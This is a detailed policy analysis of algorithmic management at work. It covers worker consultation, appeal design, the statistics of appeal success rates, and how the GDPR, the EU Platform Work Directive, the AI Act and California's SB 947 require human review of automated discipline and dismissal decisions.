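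If a firm only announces a measure, a packer can spot that it leaves out a safety check but has nobody to tell. If the firm consults her, she can point this out, but the firm can ignore her. If she helps design the measure, she can have the firm divide output by 7 hours instead of 8, but she probably can't question whether it should rank people by speed at all. A union can negotiate over that too, though it may have to give up something in return.

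In the OECD survey, managers at almost two-thirds of firms reported consulting workers or their representatives. This consultation could range from a request for comments to months of negotiation, and the OECD says researchers still need to find out how well such measures work.

Germany goes further than most countries by requiring a firm to get approval from its works council, an elected body that represents employees, before it introduces technology that can monitor performance. But the right to refuse is of limited use if the council cannot judge what the technology does. A policy brief from the research project INCODING found that the works councils at a German industrial company and a German delivery service both lacked the ability to analyse and shape the technology. An expert whom the workers choose and the employer pays would help.

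TechEquity (2025), an American advocacy group, calls unions the most representative and effective institutions for influencing workplace technology, but notes that only a minority of US workers belong to one. An employer without a union can still let workers elect representatives and show the draft criteria to those representatives, but it can stop listening to them at any time.

### Two German studies

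*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an OECD laboratory experiment on consultation with workers from three German manufacturing firms. The researchers used a simulated algorithmic management system that they could alter in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed how the system should work and agreed on a design that they judged would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve workers' jobs.

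*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) says the experiment found that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. The result is weaker than that, because it rests on participants' judgement of a simulation and not on output or well-being at a working factory. The three firms also come from a country where managers and works councils are used to negotiating, and Milanez calls for studies with more participants, sectors and countries. Still, the experiment is some evidence against the assumption that any improvement for workers must reduce productivity. At least in these firms, people with different interests found a design that they all thought would improve jobs without reducing productivity.

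*Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) gives a less encouraging picture of a real system. The study followed a logistics company with more than 10,000 employees as it introduced software that analyses manual work. Wearable and fixed sensors recorded how people walked, bent and lifted, each producing 3,000 to 4,000 data points a second over two weeks. The researchers interviewed managers, engineers and data scientists, and talked informally to workers during two days on site.

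The central works council had its IT committee examine the software, then agreed to a pilot at four sites, provided that the local works councils consented. After the pilot, management and the works councils signed an agreement under which workers could refuse to take part, the company could use the data only anonymously, and it could not measure anyone during breaks. The software could monitor individuals in real time, but the agreement did not allow this.

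Workers also had influence because the company needed what they knew. Engineers surveyed them about awkward workstations, faulty machines and waiting times before deciding what to measure. Workers who distrusted the project could spoil the data by not wearing their devices, removing sensors or deliberately working slowly, and engineers said this happened repeatedly. Management therefore worked hard to assure workers that there would be no individual monitoring or layoffs. Even so, workers called themselves "lab rats". Those who accepted the measurements did so mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders, not because they understood what the data was for.

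Once the company had the data, engineers and local managers worked out the improvements, such as shorter walking routes, new packaging machines and racks that required less bending. The company held no workshops where workers could discuss the results or suggest changes. Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that the system centralised knowledge and left workers with less power, although management had not set out to watch them.

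This case covers one company, and the researchers say they cannot tell how common the pattern is. But it suggests that workers have the most influence before the data exists, so they should negotiate a role in the analysis before anyone puts on a sensor. The works council had won good limits on surveillance, but these gave workers no say in how the company redesigned their jobs. Krzywdzinski and colleagues likewise advise employee representatives to push for both data protection and involvement in how a firm uses such a system.

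### Cost, delay and the case for bargaining

Employers can reasonably object that consultation uses paid time and delays any savings from the software. Cost was already the main reason that firms in the OECD survey gave for having none of these tools. If the invented firm had 20 representatives meet for three hours a week over eight weeks, consultation would take 480 paid hours and delay the software by about two months.

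However, the system wrongly flags 130 workers a month. If sorting out each mistake takes two hours of people's time, the firm loses 260 hours a month. If consultation prevented half of these mistakes, it would save 130 hours a month and make up for the 480 hours in under four months. This calculation leaves out the savings the firm loses by starting late, which could be much larger. It also leaves out the harm a wrong warning does to the worker, which the firm may never have to pay for.

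Skipping consultation can also cause delays. The logistics company would have had to repeat its measurements if enough workers had taken off their sensors. In the European countries and Japan, staff resistance was the second most common reason managers at firms without these tools gave for not adopting them. A firm that wins workers over may therefore be able to adopt them faster.

The economist Burdin and co-authors found evidence that employee representation increases the use of digital monitoring. They compared firms just above and just below a size threshold in European rules on employee representation. The result weakens the claim that works councils block technology, but the study doesn't measure how long councils take to approve it, and workers who dislike monitoring might not welcome the result.

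The benefits are also uncertain. OECD surveys of manufacturing and finance in seven countries found that consultation was associated with better outcomes for workers, but this may be because well-run firms consult more. In a 2017 laboratory experiment, Carpenter and co-authors found that output was 7 to 12 percentage points higher when workers voted on how they would be paid. However, the experiment did not involve algorithms, and it gave workers a vote, which few consultations do.

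Unions mostly want more than consultation. Finunions reports that the union movement wants workers to have a say before workplaces introduce new technology. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and that collective bargaining should cover both the decision to introduce a system and its design. They add that privacy law can't replace this bargaining, because a system may handle personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets.

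Bargaining is most justified where the system can affect someone's pay or job, because a firm has the most to gain there from ignoring an inconvenient comment. Negotiating every change to the picking lists would take a lot of time for little benefit. For those changes, an announcement and an easy way to report problems would probably be enough.

### How an appeal works

No consultation can cover every case, so workers also need a way to challenge individual decisions. For example, a hurried reviewer at the invented firm might approve the flag against the packer who spent an hour of her shift on a safety check and a medical break.

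The firm first has to tell the worker about the warning, ideally before it takes effect, and give reasons she can check. "Your performance was below standard" gives her nothing to dispute. If the firm tells her that she packed 840 units in 8 hours against a standard of 110 an hour, she can see what went wrong. It should also name the rule, say who approved the warning and give a deadline for the appeal.

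*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig workers, proposes an in-app design for such a notice. One screen shows the policy clause, the timestamped evidence, the consequence and a prominent button to start an appeal. The worker then gets a list of the proof required, a way to upload it and a date for the decision.

Many platforms fall well short of this. The Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* surveyed 727 American drivers who had lost their accounts in the previous five years. According to Futurism, 85% got no warning and 15% never got a reason. The group campaigns on the issue and surveyed only deactivated drivers, so the figures describe only those who responded.

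The packer then sends in the signed checklist as evidence. The firm already has the record of her approved break and should add it to the file itself, because she should not have to prove her innocence with data that only the firm holds.

Uber's agreement with the Drivers Union in Washington State addresses this imbalance. Uber must answer drivers' requests for information within two weeks, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries. The two sides try to settle the matter informally within 30 days. If they fail, the company must show just cause in a formal process, and a third party resolves the dispute. A centre run by the union represents drivers in eligible appeals.

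Under the agreement, drivers can appeal only if they lose access for three days or more, and not if the reason was, for example, assault, harassment or fraud, as the department explains in *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. Assault may warrant separate handling, but excluding cases by label can give the software too much power. The sample notice in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, about a selfie that did not match the driver's stored photo, is headed "Fraudulent activity". If a rule excludes every case with that label, a driver whom the software failed to recognise cannot appeal, even though a person could settle the matter by comparing the two photographs.

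Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal. Lyft says that another member of its safety team reviews the evidence. This is better than asking the same person twice, but two colleagues may share a manager and the same habits. At the invented firm, the second reviewer should not report to the first or to the supervisor who wanted the warning, and should be able to phone the packing line.

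If the packer wins her appeal, the firm has to withdraw the letter and recalculate her monthly score, which the low rate has already reduced. The lower score may have cost her a bonus, so the firm needs to recalculate that too. A worker who has lost income also needs back pay. The agreement in Washington State lets drivers collect lost earnings in some cases, and *FareShare* (2025) presents a tool that helps labour organisers estimate how much a deactivated driver has lost.

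Workers can also have a right to appeal but be mostly unable to use it. *USA: Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that the company ignored a Californian requirement to offer deactivated drivers an appeal.

### What appeal success rates measure

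Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, reports two figures from New York City that seem impossible to reconcile. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights organisation, analysed nearly 350 surveys of deactivated drivers and found that 95% of the 154 Uber drivers who had appealed were still locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, which helps drivers appeal and gets part of its funding from Uber, says that more than 4,000 drivers got their accounts back in a year, or 90% of all cases opened.

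Each side disputes the other's numbers. The guild suggested that the survey responses might be fraudulent, and Uber told Work-Bites that it could not confirm the figure of 4,000. Both rates could still be roughly right, because they cover different people. Drivers who got back to work within a week have little reason to fill in a survey for deactivated drivers. The guild's figure leaves out drivers whose cases the guild never opened, and the review panel that the guild set up with Uber does not hear accusations such as theft or assault.

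Neither figure shows how many deactivations were mistaken. The reason is easier to see at the invented firm, where the true number of mistakes is known. Suppose reviewers approve all 200 flags in a month, so that 130 of the 200 warnings are wrong. The firm could run its appeals in either of these ways:

| | Difficult to appeal, careful review | Automatic appeal, superficial review |
|---|---|---|
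| Warnings | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong warnings | 130 | 130 |
| Appeals | 20 | 200 |
| Successful appeals | 18 | 10 |
| Success rate | 90% | 5% |
| Wrong warnings corrected | 14% | 8% |

The last row assumes that every successful appeal corrected a real mistake. In both cases 65% of the warnings are wrong, yet the success rate is 90% in one and 5% in the other. The difference comes from the denominator:

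success rate = successful appeals ÷ appeals

error rate = wrong warnings ÷ all warnings

The share of appeals that succeed would match the share of warnings that were wrong only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone with a warning and the second reviewer was always right. People who appeal are rarely typical. Those with good evidence are more likely to appeal, which raises the success rate. When the penalty is severe, people with weak cases may also appeal because they have little to lose, which lowers it. Others stay silent because they don't know the procedure or are afraid of their supervisor. Most recipients in the robodebt pilots never made contact.

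Because 18 of the 20 appeals succeeded, the firm can conclude only that at least 18 of the 200 warnings, or 9%, were wrong. Anywhere from none to all of the 180 workers who did not appeal might also have been warned wrongly. To estimate how many, the firm would have to recheck a random sample of all the warnings, including those nobody disputed.

Uber told Khafagy that it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025. This shows that permanent deactivation is uncommon, but not how often it is justified.

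### Whether the affected person has any real influence

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually focuses on whether a judge, caseworker or recruiter uses the software well, and pays too little attention to whether the person they judge can understand, question and reshape the decision. Ji also thinks that a way to reverse decisions is not enough, because it usually begins after someone else has set the target.

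That fairly describes the packer's appeal. She can win because the firm divided by the wrong number of hours, but she can't use the appeal to argue that 110 units an hour is too fast.

Ji uses "opting" to mean making a choice with serious and often irreversible consequences as one's own, with some understanding of the alternatives it rules out. The illusion is that people appear to opt when they lack the capacity to do so. Ji observes that someone who complies or fails to appeal can appear to have made a meaningful choice. An employer could easily mistake the silence of those 180 workers for agreement. The logistics workers had a real right to refuse the sensors, but those who accepted them had little understanding of their purpose and no say in what followed.

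Ji's objection is a reason not to rely on workplace review alone, but it gives no reason to abandon review. Ji is mainly concerned with choices that set the direction of a life, such as a career, and makes a philosophical argument without testing any appeal procedure. A wrong warning usually matters less, and the packer needs someone who can withdraw it this week, whether or not the standard ever changes. The logistics case also shows that workers' representatives can restrict a system's purpose before it collects data.

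Ji also asks institutions to restore the options that a bad decision took away. If the packer missed a chance to become a team leader because of the warning, deleting the letter does not give her that chance back. The firm could reopen the selection or guarantee her an interview for the next post.

The firm could also let workers' representatives appeal against the standard itself. They would need to see how the firm arrived at 110, and someone other than the standard's owner would have to answer them in writing by a fixed date. According to research Ji cites, participation can merely lend legitimacy to a system if authority stays where it was, so whoever hears the appeal should be able to suspend the standard while the firm corrects it.

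## What the law requires of human review

The packer at the invented firm can appeal because the firm chose to hear appeals. The firm may also have a legal duty to have a person check her warning, depending on where she works, what kind of business it is and how much it relied on its software.

The most relevant laws are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Platform Work Directive and AI Act, and California's SB 947. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. SB 947 requires a human check when an employer relies "primarily" on software, and the Platform Work Directive gives platform workers rights even when software only supports a decision. The AI Act mostly regulates the system itself, regardless of how much weight a manager gives any one output.

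### The GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule covers any software that processes personal data, with or without AI, so it can apply to a system that only divides units by hours.

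A dismissal clearly affects a worker significantly, while a picking list does not. A written warning is harder to classify. The worker may lose nothing on the day it arrives, but a firm that dismisses people after three warnings would struggle to argue that each one is insignificant.

As an exception, a firm may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Regulators doubt that employees can consent freely, because refusing an employer is risky. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

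Article 22 gives firms a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do, because if a person takes a real part in the decision, the article does not apply and the firm does not have to prove an exception. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2018, under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. By that standard, if a reviewer approves 200 flags without opening a file, all 200 decisions are still solely automated.

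A firm that makes such decisions must tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask for the procedure and principles a firm actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. If software alone issued the packer's warning, the firm would probably have to explain that it divided her output by all her paid hours, and her appeal depends on that fact.

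### The SCHUFA and Uber cases

Two rulings from 2023 deal with firms that said a person or another company had made the decision.

SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA refused to give details, arguing that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to.

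Under the SCHUFA ruling, if an employer dismissed nearly everyone whom a vendor's system scored below 40, the score itself could count as the decision, and the vendor could be answerable for it too. The Court of Justice did not say what share of cases makes reliance "strong". In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to people with low scores.

The share of outputs that reviewers accept is useful evidence, but it cannot settle whether their review meets the legal requirement. Reviewers who accept 198 of 200 flags may not be checking them, or the flags may be very accurate. At the invented firm only 70 of the 200 flags are right, so accepting 198 would be hard to defend, but a court would not know that number and would have to examine what the reviewers did in each case.

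In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had failed to show that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and the company argued that staff at its Kraków office had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021. The drivers had not been able to put their side to anyone before Uber blocked them. The ruling puts the burden of proof on the employer, so a firm whose reviewers do careful work but keep no record of it could also lose.

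In a much larger case against the same company, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for decisions made between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated them if their ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, says that a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

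Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews. Its policies may include them now, since the authority accepts that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

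The case also shows how slow this kind of enforcement can be. A French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint. Six years later the fine is still under appeal, and three earlier Dutch fines on Uber were also unresolved in August, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A driver who lost an account in 2019 will have found other work long ago. The GDPR's maximum fine, the higher of €20 million and 4% of worldwide annual turnover, may deter large companies, but a worker who needs the job back this month has to rely on the firm's own review or go to court.

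The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act lets firms use software alone to make most significant decisions, as long as they tell the person, hear their objections and provide human intervention if asked. The old restriction remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The act treats a decision as solely automated when no person had a meaningful part in it.

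### The Platform Work Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, sets more detailed rules for platform companies. It covers companies that organise work requested by customers through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions. Its rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees, but not the invented firm's packers, who work for an ordinary employer.

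Most of its rights apply to any decision that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform can't avoid them by arguing that a person took part.

Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the system. These people must have "the competence, training and authority necessary" for the work, including the authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing it. None of the other three laws gives reviewers such explicit protection, which matters because a reviewer who rejects many flags may annoy the manager who sets her targets.

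Platforms must also evaluate regularly, and at least every two years, how individual decisions affect workers' conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives must be involved. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, and if necessary change the system or stop using it. The invented firm lacked this link from single cases back to the target. But a platform that evaluated only every two years and had the invented firm's 200 flags a month would raise 4,800 flags between evaluations, of which 3,120 would be wrong.

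Finally, under Article 10, only a human being may restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or take any other decision "of equivalent detriment". The meaning of this phrase will probably be disputed. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised couriers. Those who missed work, even because of illness or a strike, were ranked lower and lost access to shifts. If a lower ranking does not count as an equivalent detriment, a platform could leave a courier's account open and let its software offer them almost no work.

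The directive also doesn't say how carefully the person has to decide. Its rules on competence and authority apply to people who oversee and evaluate the system, and Article 10 does not expressly extend them to whoever signs a suspension. A platform might give that task to a junior employee with 30 seconds for each case. However, the GDPR also applies to platforms, so a signature that the Amsterdam court would call symbolic should fail under its Article 22.

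Article 11 sets out what workers can demand:

| Right | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and a contact person to discuss it with | Without undue delay |
| Written reasons for a suspension, termination, refusal to pay or similar decision | The day it takes effect |
| A precise written reply to a request for review | Two weeks after the request |
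| Correction of a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or compensation if that is impossible | Two weeks after the platform adopted the decision |

The last two deadlines do not fit together well. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but on a literal reading it must correct any infringement by 15 March, before it has to tell her whether there was one. National laws will need to resolve this. They might also specify who carries out the review, since Article 11 does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the original decision-maker.

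Two other provisions of the directive go further than case-by-case review. Platforms may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on employed platform workers or endanger their health, which gives those workers a legal argument against the target itself. Their representatives can also bring in an expert of their choice when a platform plans to introduce or substantially change a system. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. The German works councils that could not analyse their employers' software needed this kind of help.

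Data protection authorities enforce the rules on algorithmic management where they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the same maximum as under the GDPR. Member states set the other penalties.

None of this helps workers much until their own country passes laws to implement the EU directive, because a worker generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a dispute with a private company. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass these laws, and only four of the 27 met the deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, citing the Brussels news site EUobserver). Haász adds that Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already comply with parts of the directive. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published work plans.

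Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft by 1 December, and they want the European Commission to start proceedings promptly. The Court of Justice can fine late countries, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions warn some governments plan to use the new laws to weaken existing labour laws, although the directive forbids using it as grounds to reduce platform workers' existing protection.

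### The AI Act and the gap for ordinary employers

The EU's AI Act treats many workplace AI systems as high-risk, including those that employers use to recruit, promote or dismiss people, to monitor and evaluate them, or to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

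The act divides oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, stop the system and stay alert to automation bias, a problem few laws mention by name. The employer, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

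Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. A worker who suffers a significant adverse decision based on its output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties, and an employer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

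The act requires oversight that suits the risks and the setting, but it does not require a person to approve each output. A human on the loop, such as a supervisor who monitors the system and can stop it, may be enough even if nobody opens the packer's file before her warning goes out. An employer in the EU would have to satisfy Article 22 separately.

The act also leaves out simple software, because its definition of AI covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. It excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as "divide units by paid hours and flag anyone below 110". The packing rate would therefore probably fall outside the act, although it can do as much harm as a learned model. Robodebt's averaging would also have fallen outside it.

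According to Aloisi and De Stefano, workers get some protection from each of these three EU laws, but no single one of them reaches all the software that ordinary employers use to manage staff. In the packer's case, the directive does not apply to her employer, the AI Act probably does not apply to the calculation, and the GDPR's rule depends on showing that no person took a real part in the decision.

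The Commission plans to address this with a Quality Jobs Act, but it had not published a proposal by 9 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, gives 15 December as the planned date and describes several leaked drafts. They would ban employers from using AI to assess workers' cognitive abilities from data about their brains, with exceptions that differ between drafts. One draft would also make governments responsible for keeping algorithmic management proportionate.

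According to Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026), a leaked draft would ban algorithms from firing workers, let unions request reviews of flawed systems, and provide compensation for harm. A union could then challenge the packing standard itself. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to guarantee independent human review and to keep employers responsible for software they buy.

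Even if the Commission keeps these provisions, employers will not have to follow them soon. Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text, and *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) noted in August that the act's legal form was still undecided. The deadline for the Platform Work Directive came five years after the proposal, and most countries still missed it.

### California's SB 947

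In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told a US labour agency that the company's system automatically generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon later denied that its system fired people automatically, and said that supervisors could override the process. SmarterArticles' blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) uses these statements to introduce its discussion of California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law will apply from 1 July 2027.

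A supervisor's power to override will then not be enough in itself, because the law requires a human in the loop for some discipline and dismissal decisions. Under the final text, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces alongside earlier versions, an employer may not rely solely on an ADS to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and it may not use the output for that decision if the person cannot corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

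The law does not define "primarily", so an employer could say that the software's score was only one factor because a manager also considered the worker's attitude. But once somebody shows that the employer used an ADS for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the ADS or that it followed the rules. This clause, added in late amendments, is probably the most useful one for workers in the final text.

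Most other changes went the employers' way:

| | Earlier versions | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Reviewer's task | An independent investigation | Corroboration |
| Data on request | A copy of the last 12 months' data | A description of the data |
| State Labor Commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce the law |
| Lawsuits by workers | Allowed at first | No provision |

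Early versions of SB 947 let any worker who had suffered a violation, or their union, sue for damages. Lawmakers removed this right first, in an amendment that also dropped a limit on using personal data to set pay and a ban on relying mainly on customer ratings. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can still bring cases, but a worker whose complaint they do not take up cannot sue under SB 947's own enforcement provisions.

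A later revision changed the reviewer's task. Before that, the text required the employer to direct a human reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the worker's output or interviews with witnesses. The final text requires only corroboration. The reviewer may base it on either the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, so on a plain reading the system's own data can suffice.

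The kind of review could decide the outcome for the packer. An independent investigator would have asked what she did during the shift and found the signed checklist for the safety check. A reviewer who only corroborates the system's result could find 840 units in the scanner log and 8 paid hours in the payroll record, and calculate 105 units an hour again, without learning about the hour she spent away from packing.

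A court might read the law more strictly. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer has found misleading, and a rate that counts a safety check as slow packing is misleading. But this protects the worker only if the reviewer reaches that conclusion. The law does not require the reviewer to look beyond the system's data or set a standard for the reviewer's training, authority or independence.

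The penalty creates a similar problem. It is $500 per violation, so if the invented firm issued 200 uncorroborated warnings in a month, and each counted as one violation, it would owe $100,000. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour and a reviewer costs $60 an hour:

proper review: 200 × 0.5 hours × $60 = $6,000

repeating the calculation: 200 × 1 minute × $1 = $200

The proper review costs less than the expected penalty if the firm has more than a 6% chance of having to pay. But the firm can apparently avoid the penalty by spending $200 to have somebody check the numbers. The penalty therefore gives firms a reason to pay for that check, but much less reason to pay for the other 29 minutes of a proper review. The state can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which would raise the cost of having no check but wouldn't change how the check compares with the proper review.

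An employee who receives a warning or dismissal gets a separate written notice at the same time. In it, the employer must state that it relied primarily on an ADS, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that it may not retaliate. It must also tell the employee whom to contact, but it does not have to give the reasons for the decision. The packer could ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data, whereas earlier versions of SB 947 would have let her see the data itself, the system's output, the supporting evidence and the vendor's name. The bill gives her no right to an appeal and sets no deadline for a reply.

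It is also unclear whether the law covers her packing rate. An ADS has to be "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". Flagging workers by their recorded rate could well count as data analytics, but the definition excludes calculators and databases, and an employer might argue that working out a rate is simple division that a calculator could do.

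Other Californian rules fill some of these gaps. A 2021 warehouse law bars large employers from enforcing a quota that prevents workers from taking their breaks or following safety law. That gives the packer a claim against the quota itself, regardless of who reviewed the flag. State privacy regulations adopted in 2025, which SB 947 leaves in force, define human involvement more strictly for the businesses they cover. The reviewer must understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who only repeated the system's calculation would probably meet SB 947's test but fail this one. The employer would then have to give workers further notices and rights under the regulations.

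Unions and businesses have fought over these rules since at least 2025, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, an earlier bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, who also wrote SB 947. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 7 as too broad and too costly, and Newsom's veto message objected to requiring notices even for harmless tools. SB 947 doesn't require employers to give notice before they use a system, and it excuses them from most duplicate notices under other state laws, so it addresses much of what businesses objected to.

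The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, and SmarterArticles reports that unions called its signing a turning point. They won a ban on purely automated dismissal and the rule on the burden of proof. A union can also negotiate its own terms, because a collective agreement may waive the law if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in another way. But the bill stopped covering drivers who work as independent contractors, whose accounts automated systems often close, when "employee" replaced "worker" in its text.

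SmarterArticles objects that the scoring and monitoring continue, and that a person now only has to agree with the machine's numbers. This is a fair criticism of corroboration, but it understates the effect of the burden of proof. An employer that has to show what its reviewer did has some reason to have the reviewer do more than sign. How much this helps will depend on how often the Labor Commissioner brings cases and what evidence of corroboration the courts accept.

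### The four laws compared

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | AI Act | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2018 | When each country passes its law | 2 December 2027 for workplace systems | 1 July 2027 |
| Trigger | Software alone makes a significant decision | Software takes or supports a decision about a platform worker | An employer uses a high-risk AI system | An employer relies primarily on an ADS to discipline or dismiss |
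| Reviewer's duty | Take a real part, with authority to change the decision | Decide on suspensions and terminations; answer requests for review | Oversee the system and step in when needed | Corroborate the output, possibly from its own data |
| Worker learns | The logic and likely consequences | Written reasons, and a reply within two weeks | That the system is in use; its role, on request | That a person corroborated the output; a description of the data, on request |
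| Enforcement | Data protection authorities and courts | Data protection and other national authorities, and courts | Market surveillance authorities | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| Covers the packer's warning? | If nobody took a real part and the effect is significant | No | Probably not | Probably |

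## Why reviewers approve outputs they should reject

Reviewers often approve bad outputs, even though the laws on human review rest on the assumption that they will reject them. The reasons range from reviewers' habits of attention to the way a firm designs its forms. The best-known dispute over whether anyone was really reviewing the outputs concerns an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore.

### What the Amazon record shows

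In a 2018 letter replying to the National Labor Relations Board, which was handling a worker's complaint about his dismissal, Amazon's lawyer described automatic warnings and terminations. Lecher (2019) reported the letter's contents for The Verge in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees*. The lawyer wrote that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one facility between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing productivity quotas. An Amazon spokesperson put the number at about 300, and the company said supervisors could override the process.

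Amazon also issued a stronger denial. In *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, an article by the Seattle radio station KUOW, the company says it is "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminates employees. It says its outside lawyer made a mistake, which the company was trying to correct with the NLRB. According to the article, the lawyer had also written that managers asked workers about absences from their stations and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. By her account, the system fired someone by itself only after several warnings.

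Each version suited its audience. A worker who says a company fired him in retaliation has a weaker case if no manager took part in the decision, while a company facing headlines about robots firing people has good reason to stress its managers' role. NLRB's *Amazon, Inc* (2018) records a retaliation charge from Baltimore, filed on 1 August 2018 and withdrawn that September. If this was the case behind the letter, as the dates suggest, no judge tested what the lawyer wrote.

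An Amazon executive gave a fuller account under oath two years later, in a lawsuit over the company's Staten Island warehouse. Stephens (2020), in *Declaration of Alexsis Stephens*, said the system proposed warnings for workers in the slowest 5% who met certain other criteria. Managers reviewed these proposals each week, before the workers knew of them, and had to hold a "seek to understand" conversation with a worker before giving any negative feedback. Stephens said managers "frequently" exempted many of the flagged workers.

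If managers worked as Stephens described, this was real review. But "frequently" is not a number, and the figure that would settle the matter is the override rate:

override rate = proposed warnings that managers rejected ÷ all proposed warnings

Stephens gave neither number. The 300 dismissals in Baltimore are no substitute, because they count only the cases that got through.

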